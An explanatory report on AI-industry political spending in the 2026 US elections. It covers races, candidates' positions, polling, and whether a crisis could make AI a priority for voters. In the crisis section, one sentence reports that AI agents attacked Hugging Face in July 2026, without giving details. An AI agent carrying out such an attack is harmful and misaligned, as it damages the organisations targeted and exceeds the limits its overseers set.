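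The two networks competed more directly in the Democratic primary for a House seat in Manhattan. Alex Bores, who wrote New York's AI law, lost in June even though Public First spent nearly twice as much supporting him as Leading the Future spent opposing him. Money alone therefore did not decide the race, but the result doesn't show that voters rejected his law, because many other things influence a Democratic primary.

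UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost* reports that Leading the Future spent $27.38 million, about half its total, on primaries, where it thought money did more to make candidates known and shape their approach to AI. Miller and colleagues found that both networks largely stopped directly supporting candidates in most general elections.

In one exception, two committees that support the industry spent $4.8 million backing Darline Graham, a Republican senator in South Carolina, who lost in a state that Trump had won by 18 points in 2024.

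White (2026), in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, counted cryptocurrency and AI committees together. Their side lost nine of the 12 competitive races called by the morning after the election. In those 12 races, the committees spent $74.7 million on the losing side and $28.3 million on the winning side. Crypto's main committee alone spent $166 million over the campaign, so these results probably reflect crypto more than AI.

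Candidates also did not always adopt their backers' opinions. Leading the Future's committee spent more than $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, the incoming Republican governor of Florida, who then supported state AI rules that the committee's funders opposed. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat and one of its main beneficiaries, called for federal guardrails. Some donors also lost goodwill over the spending. After the Bores race, OpenAI employees objected so strongly that Brockman dropped a planned second donation of $25 million.

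Still, money has an advantage when it is spent to block a law. A federal bill has to pass both houses and survive a possible presidential veto, so its opponents need to stop it at only one stage. Leading the Future's spokesman, Jesse Hunt, made the same point, saying that AI regulation "cannot pass without 60 votes in the Senate". Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to President Biden, thinks members of Congress will now fear voters more than the industry's spending. Large majorities favor regulation, which supports his view, but AI ranks low among voters' reasons for choosing a candidate.

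Public opinion has had some influence outside Washington. Greg Abbott of Texas and Josh Shapiro of Pennsylvania, governors from opposite parties, both became more sceptical of data centres as the election approached. Andrew Mamo, a Democratic adviser, attributed this to public resistance, but he had not seen their private polling. Manny Rutinel of Colorado and Scott Wiener of California, who both wrote state AI laws, won House seats in the election and may help write a federal law. Their victories are weak evidence that voters were demanding one, because Public First's support and the national swing to the Democrats could both have helped them win.

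### Whether a crisis would change this

The best objection to this is that an issue's importance to voters can rise very quickly. Just before September 2001, hardly any Americans told Gallup that terrorism was the country's most important problem, but nearly half did the month after the attacks. A politician who treats AI as a minor issue because 1 percent of voters chose it may be unprepared if many more voters care about it by the next election.

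Reason makes a milder version of this argument about data centres. Only 3 percent of voters name data centres as the country's main issue, but hardly anybody would have done so in 2024. In an AI Policy Institute poll, 74 percent of voters said AI would become a more important political issue. Greg Casar, who chairs the progressive caucus in the House, called the election an "early tremor" of a larger upheaval over AI.

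The events of 2026 suggest that an alarming incident is not enough to make AI a priority for voters. AI agents attacked Hugging Face in July and the heads of leading laboratories called for a slower pace in September, but in November AI still came last among the reasons voters gave in Cygnal's poll. Those incidents mostly harmed companies, and many people had not heard of them. Data centres became a political issue because people could see them and blamed them for higher bills. A cyberattack that cut off a city's electricity, or sudden layoffs in a large occupation, would affect people just as directly and might matter far more at the next election.

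Greater public attention could also make agreement harder. Jacobson and colleagues note that policy areas the public follows closely get more attention from politicians and may be more prone to party conflict. The state legislators in their study cooperated while few voters were watching. After a crisis, the parties would probably compete to define it. Republicans might respond to an attack from abroad with export controls and security tests, and Democrats might respond to mass layoffs with restrictions on companies. If the issue became identified with one party, a crisis could increase the pressure for a federal law while making it harder to get 60 votes in the Senate.
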